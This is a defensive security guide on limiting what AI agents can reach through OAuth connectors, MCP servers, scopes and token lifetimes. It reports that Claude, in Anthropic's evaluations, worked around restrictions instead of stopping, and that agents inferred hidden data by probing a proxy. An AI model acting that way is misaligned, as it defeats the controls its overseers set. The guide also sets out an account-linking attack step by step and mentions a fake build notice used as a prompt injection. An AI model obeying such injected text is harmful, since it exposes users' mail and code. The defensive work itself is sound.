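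The difference between 40.55% and 91.8% doesn't show that the problem grew over the summer, because Padilla's percentage measures missing OAuth, and a server without OAuth may still authenticate its callers with a fixed key. The samples can't be added together either, since the same server can appear in both. The population also changes quickly, and 41.6% of the 464 servers in Padilla's third run had gone three days later. Padilla reads this as a sign that developers deploy without security review, though a free hosting service that suspends idle projects could explain some of the disappearances. Padilla also lists Zhou and colleagues as having disclosed no vulnerabilities, which contradicts their own account of nine CVE entries, so each study is best read for its own findings.

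Both studies count a forgotten demonstration server the same as one with a million users. Neither estimates the risk in the connectors most people use, those built into Claude or ChatGPT or listed in their directories. A directory listing doesn't prove that a connector is safe. The useful response for the engineer is to test the particular server. Someone with the operator's permission can connect without a credential and request a record from a test account. If the server returns the record, the company should reject the connector.

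### Whether it links the right account

A server can check its callers carefully and still attach a token to the wrong person. This can happen on integration platforms, which connect many users to many services, and on any MCP server that signs in to another company's service on its users' behalf. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 had such an onward connection. Suppose the engineer's company uses a platform of this kind:

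1. An attacker opens an ordinary account on the platform, starts to connect a mailbox and copies the sign-in link that the platform produces.
2. The attacker sends the link to the engineer with a note about reconnecting the build notices.
3. The engineer sees the mail service's genuine consent screen, with the platform's real name on it, and approves.
4. The mail service sends its one-time code to the platform, which exchanges it for tokens and stores them under the account that started the connection.

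That account belongs to the attacker, whose agent can now read the engineer's mail. PKCE doesn't prevent this because it only checks that the same program started and finished the sign-in, and the platform did both. The platform also has to check that the same person did both, by tying each attempt to the browser session that began it. The same mistake can also link the attacker's storage account to the engineer's agent, which then saves its reports there.

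A company can test for this with two platform accounts of its own. It starts a connection in one browser under the first account, opens the link in another browser where only the second account is signed in, and approves access. A safe platform will not complete the connection. If the mailbox appears under the first account, the platform is unsafe to use. The test is important because the attack would be undetectable at the mail service afterwards, where the record would show the right app, user and scopes as usual.

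### What tools it offers, and what arrives later

The engineer's job needs tools that search mail, read files in two repositories and fetch objects from a storage bucket. Before approving a connector for build reports, someone should read the complete tool list and question any tool the job doesn't need, such as one that deletes messages. But the list only covers the tools the connector has at the time of the review, and these may change later.

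PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* followed 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of them (37%) had changed in some way. Permissions were only one of the things it counted, but a headline based on its figures spread in July, claiming that a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors had changed their permissions within six weeks. Antipov's report carried a version of that headline.

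| What changed | How many |
| --- | --- |
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 tools |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 descriptions |
| Different inputs | 664 tools |
| Connectors that began giving the model instructions | 283 connectors |
| New OAuth scopes | 86 scopes |
| New network endpoints | 50 connectors |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools able to write | 21 connectors |
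| Single tools reclassified from reading to writing | 12 tools |
| New places to appear, such as Claude Desktop | 8 connectors |

New permissions in the strict sense were rare, and a few connectors seem to account for most of them. Slack's connector went from 1 scope to 34, Dropbox's went from none to 8, and Brex's added 16. If those examples are counted the same way as the total, three connectors account for 57 of the 86 new scopes, and at most 32 connectors gained any. That would be a little over 1% of the sample, not a third. The nine minutes in the title is also an average across the whole catalogue, most of which didn't change. PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, so it has a reason to choose the alarming figure, though it also published the breakdown that corrects it.

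The narrower count may still understate the problem, because a connector can gain abilities without a new scope. Under OAuth, a refresh token can't obtain broader access than the user approved, so a connector that wants a new scope normally has to send the user back to the consent screen, where the user can refuse. A new tool doesn't require this step if the existing token already covers it. For example, Google's consent screen for Claude's Gmail connector mentions permission to send mail. An engineer who wanted only a mail search has therefore given Claude a token that can send, and the remaining limit is a setting in Claude. By default, Claude asks for approval before sending each message, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. If a vendor with a token like that adds a "send" tool, the mail service doesn't need to ask the user for consent again.

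Changes to a connector's wording can also matter. During the study, ChatGPT added a field in which a connector can write instructions directly into the model's context, and 283 connectors were using it by the end of June. PromptArmor says most of these instructions explain how to use the connector well. Aleph's connector instructs the agent to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete. This is an ordinary way for a developer to collect bug reports, but the feedback could include whatever confidential data the user was working on.

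Nobody can review all of this by hand. GitHub's connectors alone had 97 change events in the study, about two a day. A small company could save a copy of the tool list, scopes and server address on the day of approval, then check each month only for new tools that can write, new scopes and a new address. PromptArmor suggests using a connector's past rate of change to predict its future rate, which seems reasonable, although a vendor that fixes faults quickly would also score badly. It also helps to find out beforehand whether new tools are on by default. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* notes that Claude has a permission setting for each tool, so an administrator can allow the three the engineer needs and leave the rest off.

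### Where the services list their grants

Even a careful approval process misses connections that people make without asking. The services' own lists of grants are the best way to find these, because a service has to record a grant to honour it. Google keeps its records in three places.

The "Accessed apps" list in the admin console covers the whole organisation and shows each app's name, client ID (the identifier Google assigns to it), number of users and scopes. A new app typically takes 24 to 48 hours to appear.

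An administrator can use the interface described in Google's *REST Resource* to list every app to which a particular user has issued a token. Each entry gives the app's client ID, display name and scopes, but not the date of the grant, the last use or the account on the app's side. The console has a similar page for each user. Push Security's *Investigating user delegated OAuth tokens in Google Workspace* criticises that page because it shows neither the publisher nor whether Google has verified the app. Developers choose their apps' display names, so anyone checking for a particular app should search by client ID. For this reason, Vercel published a client ID after its breach and asked Workspace administrators to look for it immediately.

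Google's log of OAuth events records each grant and revocation with the user, the app, the scopes, the time and usually an IP address, according to *OAuth log events*. By default it shows only the last seven days, so finding an older grant requires changing the date filter. Only certain editions, such as Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus, also record the requests an app makes after it is connected. On a cheaper plan, the company can see that the engineer connected an agent in March but not how often the agent has used Gmail since. The log also has new fields for AI agents, but for now it can identify the agent's product only for Google's own Workspace Studio.

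The other services organise their records differently, and the gaps are in different places.

| Service | Where to look | What the list leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Workspace | "Accessed apps", each user's tokens and the OAuth log | The account on the app's side, and on some editions the app's requests |
| Microsoft Entra, which manages sign-ins for Microsoft 365 | "Enterprise applications", then the permissions of each one | Which applications are AI agents, and how each one uses its access (the sign-in and activity logs are separate) |
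| GitHub | The organisation's installed apps, its OAuth app policy and its fine-grained tokens | Which members have authorised an OAuth app, and members' classic access tokens unless the organisation uses single sign-on |
| Salesforce | "Connected Apps OAuth Usage" in Setup | Integrations that log in with a username and password, and the records an app has read |
| AWS | Users, access keys and roles, separately in each AWS account | The product that holds a key, and temporary credentials already issued |

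Unlike the other services, AWS has no consent screen for most agents, because they reach it with a key or a role. An access key labelled "build-report" could be in the engineer's agent, in a vendor's database or in both. The only way to keep track is to give every agent its own key or role and write down where it went.

Microsoft's customers have another difficulty because several consoles appear to show the same information. *Going Deeper* (Trent, 2026) describes an organisation whose Microsoft 365 admin center showed 122 MCP connections while two security consoles showed 5. Both figures were correct. The 122 were connectors available or turned on for Microsoft's Copilot, and the 5 were servers that Microsoft's security software had detected. Neither figure includes the grants that employees have made to outside agents, which are listed in Entra. Microsoft also has a page for "shadow AI",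 meaning AI tools that staff use without approval, but it is still in preview (Microsoft, 2026).

The company therefore needs its own register as well. For each connection, it should record the person, the agent account, the operator, the client ID or key, the scopes, the token holder, the purpose and the date of approval. It can then compare the register with the services' lists and should explain any connection that appears in only one of them. To learn what a list can show, it can connect a harmless test app and wait to see where it appears.

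The agent account belongs in the register because agents under one account may share connections. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, retells how Shane Mac, the head of a software company, set up a personal "CFO" agent with read-only access to his bank accounts. It was supposed to report to a private group chat called "My Personal Exec Team", but on its first monthly run it posted his balance, savings and largest expenses to the "Exec-team" channel in his company's Slack. Mac had connected the work Slack to one of his agents, and all of them could use it. A register with one line per agent would probably have listed the bank under the CFO agent and Slack under another, so nobody would have seen that the CFO agent could post his bank details to Slack.

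### Grants to personal Claude accounts

According to a claim made in September 2026, administrators cannot see or revoke the access employees give to personal Claude accounts. Suppose the engineer gets tired of waiting for approval, signs in to a personal Claude account at home and connects the work mailbox. Anthropic offers its Google connectors to all users, so nothing in Claude prevents this.

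The claim is mostly wrong for Google Workspace. The engineer has to sign in to the work Google account and consent, and Google records the grant against that account, whichever email address the engineer used for Claude. The administrator can find Claude in the list of accessed apps, find the engineer's name in the log or the user's token list, and delete the tokens through the same interface that lists them.

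Deleting them may not be enough, because the engineer can consent again, as 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* points out. To prevent that, the administrator has to block the app in the console. If the administrator restricts a whole service, such as Gmail, every app they haven't trusted stops working, and Google revokes its tokens. These controls affect Claude too, and Anthropic tells users what to do when they see a message that their institution's administrator needs to review the app.

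The claim is right about the Claude side of the connection. Google's token record doesn't identify the Claude account, so an administrator can see that the engineer has authorised Claude but not whether the token belongs to the company's Claude workspace or to a personal account. In its instructions, Anthropic tells administrators to mark "Claude" as trusted and mentions no separate app for company plans. If there is only one app, a company that approves Claude for its own workspace also allows its staff to connect personal Claude accounts. The workspace's owner can turn off connectors in the workspace, but not in an employee's personal account. Asking the engineer may be the only practical way to find out which account the token belongs to.

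An administrator can't reach what Claude has already read, either. Anthropic keeps data from connectors with the chat where the user requested it, and the user can delete it by deleting the chat. If the engineer leaves the company, the administrator can cut off the mailbox, but the contracts Claude quoted in March will remain in the engineer's personal Claude account. If criminals copy that account's login session, as they did with the Claude users in Zorz's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (2026), Google's list of grants won't change.

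Some connections to personal accounts leave no entry under Claude's name. If the engineer's Claude account connects to the mailbox through another company's MCP server, the grant appears under that company's app. An agent that works in a browser where the engineer is already signed in may not need a grant. So if an administrator searches for "Claude" and finds nothing, that rules out only the direct connection.

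Preventing unwanted connections is easier than detecting them, but an administrator has to change the settings. By default, Google lets users sign in to any third-party app, and the app can request unrestricted access to that user's data. An administrator can instead block every app that nobody has reviewed and let staff request the ones they want. It is better to approve an app under "Specific Google data", which limits it to listed scopes, than under "Trusted", which opens every Workspace service to it. Heaton says most Microsoft 365 setups also don't stop employees from connecting an agent, so an Entra administrator should check the user-consent setting.

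Google also announced new controls on November 24, 2026, on how AI assistants reach Gmail and its other office applications. Business customers and developers complained that the controls could make it harder to build agents, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*. A company that set its Workspace policy before that date should review it and check that the six o'clock job still runs.

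## Limiting what a connector may do

Once the company has approved a connector, someone has to decide what its token may do. A limit enforced by the service applies to anyone who presents the token, whether that is the engineer's agent, the same agent after it has read a stranger's instructions, or a thief who broke into a vendor. Agent products and connectors can also switch off individual tools, which is worth doing but gives no protection once somebody else has the token. An instruction such as "read only the two build repositories" isn't a limit, because an agent can disregard it. In most of the cases in Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

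### GitHub

An agent can connect to GitHub in three ways, which differ mainly in how many repositories come with the connection.

An OAuth app acts as the user who authorised it and can reach every repository that user can, subject to its scopes. It needs the `repo` scope to read private code. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* says that `repo` also covers writing code, managing collaborators, creating webhooks (automatic messages to another server when something happens in a repository) and managing some of the organisation's own resources, such as team memberships. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* says there is currently no read-only scope for source code. So if the engineer's account can write to all 120 repositories, an agent that needs to read only two of them gets permission to change all 120. An agent that only reads issues in private repositories also needs `repo`. An organisation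 can require its owner's approval for each OAuth app, but an approved app can still reach everything there that the token's user can see.

A fine-grained personal access token is much narrower. The engineer creates it by hand, chooses the company's organisation, selects the two repositories and grants read access to their contents. The organisation can require an administrator to approve the token before it works on anything private. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* lists some gaps:

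- One token can't cover two organisations.
- It can't reach Packages, GitHub's store for published software.
- It can't use the Checks API, through which many build systems report their results. The engineer's agent gets its results by email, but a similar agent without a mailbox might need this.

Every fine-grained token can also read all public repositories on GitHub. This exposes none of the company's secrets, but it lets the agent fetch text written by strangers. The older "classic" tokens are a poor substitute because, like an OAuth app, they can access every repository the user can.

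The third option is a GitHub App, which an organisation's owner or a repository's administrator installs on chosen repositories. It has separate permissions for areas such as code, issues and pull requests. GitHub gives the example of a build tool that can read code and write only the build's status. For anything long-lived, GitHub recommends an App over a personal token. But the App's creator chooses the permissions. The company can confine a vendor's App to two repositories, but if the vendor asked for write access, the company has to accept it or not use the App. A company that wants to control both the repositories and the permissions can register its own App.

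GitHub's MCP server can further limit what an agent does with these credentials. By default, it offers tools for repositories, issues and pull requests. A team can instead enable individual tools, such as the one that fetches a file, and combine them with a read-only mode (GitHub, 2025). The tools shown to the agent also depend on the credential, according to GitHub (2026). With a classic token, the server hides the tools that the token can't use. With a fine-grained token, it shows every tool, and GitHub's API rejects forbidden requests. With OAuth, the remote server requests further scopes as tasks require them. This avoids granting broad access at the start, but an OAuth app still needs the broad `repo` scope once the agent has to read a private file.

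### Gmail

Gmail's scopes separate reading from sending fairly well. This table follows the list that Google publishes for developers.

| Scope | Reading | Sending | Changing and deleting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `gmail.metadata` | Labels and headers, without the body | No | No |
| `gmail.readonly` | All messages and settings | No | No |
| `gmail.send` | No | Yes | No |
| `gmail.compose` | Drafts | Yes | Drafts only |
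| `gmail.modify` | All messages | Yes | Yes, except permanent deletion that bypasses the trash |
| `https://mail.google.com/` | All messages | Yes | Yes, including permanent deletion |

None of these scopes, nor any other on Google's list, can limit access by label, sender or date, so an application that can read one build notice can read all 40,000 messages. Some scopes let a Gmail add-on see messages only while the add-on is running, but they are meant for a tool that a person opens inside Gmail, so they don't help with a job that runs at six in the morning. If the build system puts the repository and the result in the subject line, `gmail.metadata` might be enough. The agent could then see the senders and subject lines of the engineer's messages, but not the contracts.

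The `gmail.compose` scope permits sending as well as drafting, despite its name. Google's Gmail MCP server uses it together with `gmail.readonly`, according to Google, so a company that wants an agent to read and draft mail also gives it a token that can send mail. xAI starts Grok's connector with `gmail.readonly` and requests more only after an administrator turns on tools that need it. Workato's *Gmail MCP server* describes a connector that by default requests permission to read, send and modify mail and to edit labels. If an administrator connects a Google service account to Claude Tag without entering any scopes, the connector requests `cloud-platform`, a broad scope for Google Cloud, according to Anthropic's documentation.

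The best workaround is a separate mailbox. Anthropic confirms that Claude can reach only the Google account that the user has connected, so the company can control what the agent reads by controlling what arrives in that account:

1. The company creates an account for the agent, such as builds@ followed by its domain.
2. It sets the build system to send notices there. If that isn't possible, a filter in the engineer's mailbox forwards only those notices.
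3. It configures the new mailbox to reject mail from anyone except the build system, or the engineer if the filter forwards the notices.
4. It connects the agent to this account with `gmail.readonly` and disconnects the engineer's own mailbox.

Without the third step, a stranger who guesses the address can still send the agent a fake notice. The company should also not use the account as a recovery address for anything else, since the agent could then read password-reset links. The company has to pay for and secure another account, but that seems a modest burden compared with exposing the rest of the engineer's mail.

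### AWS

AWS can limit access more precisely than GitHub or Gmail, down to a group of files, but the company using AWS has to write those limits itself.

The usual starting point is a role, an identity that has permissions but no permanent key. A program that is allowed to take the role receives temporary credentials for it. The role's trust policy determines who may take it, and its permissions policy determines what they may then do. For the build report, the permissions policy could be this short:

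```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::build-logs/nightly/*"
  }]
}
```

It permits reading any object in the bucket `build-logs` whose name begins with `nightly/`. If the agent doesn't know the exact names, it also needs permission to list them, which a condition can restrict to the same prefix. If the company encrypts the logs with a key that it manages in AWS, the role also needs permission to decrypt with that key.

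A resource policy is attached to the bucket instead of the role. The company can use one to refuse everybody except a few named identities, which protects the logs from other roles that are too broad. But resource policies can also add access. Within one AWS account, either the role's policy or the bucket's policy is generally enough to permit a request, provided that nothing explicitly denies it. If another bucket in the account has a policy that admits everyone in the company, the carefully written role can read that bucket as well. (When the role and the bucket belong to different accounts, both sides have to permit the request.)

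A session policy narrows a role for one use. The program that takes the role supplies the policy at that moment, and the credentials it gets allow only what both the role and the session policy permit. Each morning's session could therefore be limited to last night's folder. The agent shouldn't take the role itself, because it could leave out the session policy and get all of the role's permissions. A proxy like the one described earlier can take the role and supply the policy instead.

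The engineer can instead paste in a personal access key, which is quick but lets the agent do anything the engineer can do in the account. Even AWS's ready-made ReadOnlyAccess policy lets the agent read the objects in every bucket in the account unless another policy denies access.

### The build report before and after

| Service | Broad grant | Narrow grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | An OAuth app with `repo` can read and write all 120 repositories | A fine-grained token or the company's own GitHub App can read two repositories |
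| Gmail | `gmail.modify` on the work account lets the agent read 40,000 messages, send as the engineer and put mail in the trash | `gmail.readonly` on a separate account lets it read build notices |
| AWS | The engineer's key permits whatever the engineer may do | A role permits reading the nightly logs in one bucket |

The agent can still complete its task with the narrow permissions. If it saves its report in its provider's product, none of the three connections needs write access. Nobody needs to grant anything as broad as the "Allow All" permissions that a Vercel employee gave Context AI.

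Scopes can't limit a connector to part of the work mailbox, because even `gmail.readonly` covers every message. Moving the notices the connector needs to a separate account solves this. The token for that account still covers its whole mailbox, but not the work mailbox.

The narrow grants would stop the fake build notice from working, because GitHub would reject the requests to read the configuration file and post the comment. The agent could still read a configuration file in one of the two permitted repositories, including old versions that contain a password someone has since removed. Build logs can also contain secrets, because a failing program sometimes prints its own credentials. Before connecting the agent, the company should search the two repositories and the logs for secrets and replace any it finds.

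It should also test the limits with the agent's own credentials by trying to read a file from a third repository, post a comment, send an email and fetch an object from another bucket. GitHub, Google and AWS should refuse all four requests. If the agent itself declines, the test hasn't shown that the service would stop it.

### Authorising the task instead of the permission

Better scopes would fix some of these problems, but a scope permits a kind of operation, such as "send mail", while a task usually needs a particular one, such as sending this report to that address. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, which authorises particular operations. The user writes down a task, and each service accepts only the requests that the task requires.

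Their main example is a request to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000. Ordinary OAuth would give the agent permission to make transfers, without fixing the amount or the recipient. PAuth works as follows:

1. The user reviews and signs the text of the task. The signed text goes to both banks, so the agent can't alter it.
2. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The bank never runs this program. It uses a fixed procedure to extract a description of the requests it should expect, which the paper calls a slice. Chase's slice permits one transfer to the Citi card, equal to the balance divided by four, provided that the balance is over $1,000.
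3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records both the number and where it came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that $1,200 is over the threshold, works out that a quarter is $300, and compares the amount and the recipient with the request.
5. If the agent asks for $301, or for $300 to go to somebody called John, the request doesn't match. Chase then asks the user about that exact transfer.

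With the signed envelope, Chase doesn't have to trust the agent to report the balance correctly, and the user doesn't have to approve intermediate numbers.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks involving banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping, using simulated services. PAuth stopped all 634 requests they made that the tasks didn't call for, such as payments to a different recipient, uses of the wrong tool and attempts to skip a condition. With the original wording, 71 of the tasks ran without a prompt to the user. All 100 did after the researchers rewrote them to include every detail. For example, one original task was to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" in Slack, and the rewritten version named the colleague and the two channels.

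A token with the right scope would have permitted many of the 634 requests, so ordinary scopes leave a gap. The requests aren't a count of attacks or losses. The researchers wrote them, and nobody tried to find wording that would make a bank's model produce the wrong slice. "Stopped" means the service showed the user a prompt, which a hurried user might accept.

The running cost is small. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model, and each service pays this once per task. Adoption is harder, because every participating service has to run a language model and add the checks. A company could run a trusted proxy for services that don't, but the company would then depend on that proxy, which would hold the OAuth tokens.

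PAuth also has some weaknesses that the test results don't settle:

- Every service involved sees the full text of the task. GitHub would learn what the engineer wants from the mailbox.
- The design assumes that the user reads each task carefully before submitting it.
- It authorises an agent and not a session, so without separate protection, an agent could replay a permitted request from another session.
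- A slice can be looser than the user's words. In one test, the user asked to refund 10.00 that had just arrived from a friend, and the slice looked for the first recent incoming payment of that amount. Nothing in it checked for the friend, so it could accept a refund to a stranger who had sent the same sum.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a bad translation will nearly always cause an unnecessary prompt, because it could do harm only if it happened to match an attacker's chosen account and amount. This argument is convincing when the attacker picks an arbitrary account, but weaker when the agent and the bank's model misinterpret the task in the same way.

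PAuth would be a poor fit for the engineer's job because the agent has to read the logs before it can decide which source files to open, and PAuth can't predict values that depend on how a model interprets a document. Under the paper's design, each of these file requests would trigger a prompt at six in the morning, when nobody is there to answer it. PAuth is better suited to payments and bookings, where the task determines the values and mistakes are expensive.

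### Richer OAuth requests and checks at the tool boundary

OAuth has an extension for more detailed consent, Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396, published in 2023). Instead of a bare scope, an application can send the service structured details for the user to approve, such as an amount and a recipient. Sharma and colleagues object that these values must be known when the user consents, which is impossible for an amount such as "a quarter of my balance". For a task with many steps, the user would end up approving every request.

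That objection is strong for one-off tasks but weaker for recurring jobs. The engineer's agent needs the same two repositories and the same kind of email every night. If Gmail accepted a request limited to "messages with the label *builds*", the engineer could approve it once and wouldn't need a second mailbox. But each service has to define and enforce such limits, and Gmail's published scopes offer nothing like this.

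A company can check requests on their way to a service instead of waiting for the service to add limits. Microsoft offers a simple version of this in its Azure agent. Whoever sets up a connector chooses which operations the agent can use and can lock individual values. If the recipient of an email is locked to the on-call address, the agent can write the subject and body, but the message always goes to that address. A gateway inserts the locked value after the request leaves the agent, so a prompt injection can't change it. Locking values restricts what the agent can do with an allowed operation, but only when the value is known in advance.

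Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate proxy in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. The proxy checks each request against rules, can narrow a search before it reaches the service, and removes records or fields from the answer before the model sees them. The owner of the data sets the maximum access, and whoever builds the agent can only reduce it. For the engineer, the proxy could hold a Gmail token with read access to all mail and pass on only messages from the build system.

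The researchers tested agents built on four models on 71 tasks in imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track software issues and IT requests. Some agents had no rules about data, some had six rules in their prompt, and some had both the rules and the proxy.

| Result | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
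| An exact protected value appeared in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these three failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent did what the user asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent did the permitted work safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

With the written rules, the agents revealed much less protected data in their answers, but the models still received nearly as much of it. A company that tests an agent only by reading its replies could miss this. The fall from 57.6% to 0.2% somewhat overstates the typical benefit, because some scenarios had more variants than others. When Millstone and colleagues gave each scenario equal weight, the proxy reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). They work for Redpanda, which has a production version of the system, but they released a simplified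 version of the proxy, and the effect is large enough to take seriously despite the possible conflict of interest.

A few leaks remained. In four trials, an agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another, the proxy hid an email field but allowed searches on it, so the agent uncovered the hidden data by searching for fragments of addresses and using the number of matches to tell which were right.

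Limits on accumulated actions would help here, but few systems have them. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and named such limits as one of the two main unresolved problems, along with enforcement at the moment an agent uses a tool. The engineer's company could set a crude limit itself, using a proxy that stops the agent after 100 messages. A normal morning might involve 20, so the limit would never interfere with the report, but it would prevent a sweep of the whole mailbox.

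### Whether narrow access costs too much

One objection to these limits is that they make an agent less useful, because it can't follow a problem wherever it leads. Suppose the two repositories fail to build because somebody changed a shared library in a third. An agent with access to all 120 might find the change in a minute. If it has access only to the two, it can only report that the cause seems to lie elsewhere, and the engineer has to finish the investigation by hand.

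In tests by Millstone and colleagues, the proxy reduced the share of completed requests from 79.1% to 60.9%. Most of the fall may come from 12 of the 71 tasks, about a sixth, in which the user asked for something that the rules forbade or held for approval. An agent that obeyed the rules couldn't complete those. In the 54 tasks where the proxy had to trim a request or an answer, agents completed 71.7%, so trimming may also prevent agents from completing some tasks. Only five tasks were ordinary requests that the proxy should have passed unchanged. Agents completed 90.0% of those, but five tasks are far too few to show how often a proxy would get in the way of normal work.

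A narrow grant can also do harm that nobody notices. Millstone and colleagues warn that an agent may mistake a filtered view for a complete one. The engineer's agent might blame the wrong change with some confidence because it never saw the right one. The report should therefore list every request that a service refused. If the same library keeps appearing in that list, the engineer can add the third repository, giving the agent access to three instead of 120.

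The other half of the objection is that users would face too many prompts. Of the 100 tasks that Sharma and colleagues used, 44 needed at least three requests and 26 needed at least five, and a person who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. Sharma and colleagues argue that users in this position turn on automatic approval, and Millstone and colleagues give a similar warning about tired approvers. Neither team measured this, but it is plausible.

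A narrow scope limits what an agent can do without constantly asking people for approval. When the agent requests a repository outside its grant, GitHub refuses and the run continues. If the token instead has broad permissions, a person has to catch the bad requests one prompt at a time. That safeguard fails completely in a scheduled run if the product carries on without an answer, as Microsoft's Azure agent does in autonomous mode. Microsoft suggests using a separate connector for unattended work, with only trusted read operations.

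No engineer is present to answer prompts during the six o'clock job, so each operation should be either permitted or impossible. Prompts make more sense when the engineer is at the keyboard, but even then they are best kept for rare actions with serious consequences, such as deleting a bucket. An engineer investigating an unusual failure in person may reasonably want an agent that can read all 120 repositories for an afternoon. The engineer can use a fine-grained token to grant that read access without write access.

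## Limiting how long access lasts

Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with the engineer's tokens, and expiry can limit how long the thief can keep doing it. The mailbox connection has four separate time limits:

1. The access token expires, usually after about an hour.
2. The refresh token expires on a fixed date or after some period without use.
3. The grant ends, if the user or the service set an end date.
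4. The engineer's login to the agent product ends when it times out or the engineer signs out.

Signing out of the agent product ends only the login, so the six o'clock job still runs. Signing out of Google doesn't stop it either. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains that the browser session only starts the authorisation, and that the application can keep using its refresh token after the session ends.

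People often confuse how long a refresh token lasts with how long the user's grant lasts. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) proposes that services report the two separately. In its example, a service requires applications to exchange their refresh token at least every seven days, and a user grants access for ten. If the application refreshes on day 2, the new token lasts seven days, and the grant has eight left. If it refreshes on day 7, the new token lasts only three days, because a refresh token must not outlast the grant. An application that first tries to refresh on day 8 gets an error, although the grant has two days left. The proposal is a draft that was due to lapse on 9 November 2026 unless renewed. OAuth sets no rule for how long refresh tokens last, so a failed request may be the first sign that an application's access has ended.

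### The limits at five services

| Service and credential | Short-lived part | Long-lived part | What ends the long-lived part if nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, OAuth | About an hour | Refresh token with no fixed end | Six months without use |
| Microsoft, OAuth | 60 to 90 minutes, sometimes up to 28 hours | Refresh token with no fixed end | 90 days without use |
| GitHub, OAuth app | None by default | Access token with no fixed end | A year without use |
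| GitHub App acting for a user | 8 hours by default | Refresh token, replaced at each use | Six months without use |
| GitHub App acting for itself | 1 hour | The App's private key | Nothing |
| GitHub, fine-grained token | None | The token itself, for up to a year or with no expiry | Its expiry date, or a year without use |
| Salesforce, OAuth | Two hours without activity by default | Refresh token, traditionally valid until someone revokes it | Nothing, unless an administrator sets a limit |
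| AWS | 1 hour by default for a role | A user's access key | Nothing |

Some of these values depend on a setting. Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes* explains that an administrator can set access tokens to last anywhere from ten minutes to just under a day, but has not been able to set the lifetime of refresh tokens since January 2021. Refresh tokens for single-page web apps last 24 hours instead of 90 days. Google says that if a developer leaves an app for outside users in "Testing", its refresh tokens expire after seven days. A company that builds its own Gmail connector and forgets to change this setting will find that the connector fails every week.

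Until August 2026, GitHub's OAuth apps had no expiring tokens. An app's developer can now opt in to access tokens that last eight hours and refresh tokens that last six months (GitHub, 2026), but the app's users can't opt in themselves. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* warns that the owner of a GitHub App can configure its user tokens never to expire. According to GitHub's *Refreshing user access tokens*, tokens issued while expiry was off still don't expire after the owner turns it back on, so somebody has to delete them.

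Companies have more control over the personal tokens that their staff create. GitHub lets an organisation cap their lifetime at anywhere from 1 to 366 days. The cap applies when someone uses a token as well as when they create it, so existing tokens that exceed it stop working in that organisation (*New PAT rotation policies preview and optional expiration for fine-grained PATs*, 2024). Other services are also limiting token lifetimes. Zendesk, which makes customer support software, is making token expiry compulsory in 2026.

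Limits based on disuse work well for removing connections that people tried once and forgot, but they don't cut off a forgotten agent that runs every morning, because each run counts as use. The engineer's Google connection could last for years this way.

### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the theft of a credential until the thief can no longer use it or anything obtained with it. Its length depends mainly on which credential the thief has.

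A thief who steals only an access token can use it until it expires or until someone detects the theft and revokes it, whichever comes first. If the service doesn't recheck tokens after issuing them, revocation has no effect and the thief keeps access until the token expires. For this reason, the UK's Ministry of Justice, in *Token Lifetime Policy*, refuses its developers' requests for longer-lived tokens. If the ministry allowed eight-hour tokens and a thief took one, it couldn't end the session until the eight hours were up.

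With a usable refresh token, the thief can obtain new access tokens until somebody revokes it. The window is the time to detect and revoke, plus the remaining life of any access token that the service doesn't recheck. (Some refresh tokens are unusable without the application's own secret, but a thief who has broken into the token holder may well find that too.)

This table gives the longest window of access in each case, assuming that the thief has a newly issued access token at the start or at the moment of revocation and that the service doesn't recheck the token.

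| What the thief has | Time to detect and revoke | Window with one-hour access tokens | Window with ten-minute access tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An access token only | 10 days | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| A refresh token | 10 days | 10 days and 1 hour | 10 days and 10 minutes |
| A refresh token | 24 hours | 25 hours | 24 hours and 10 minutes |
| A refresh token | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour and 10 minutes |

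Cutting the lifetime of access tokens from an hour to ten minutes always shortens a thief's access by 50 minutes. That is an 83% reduction for a thief who has only an access token, but about 0.3% for one who has a refresh token and goes unnoticed for ten days. With a stolen refresh token, the reduction is substantial only if the company can detect the theft within an hour or two.

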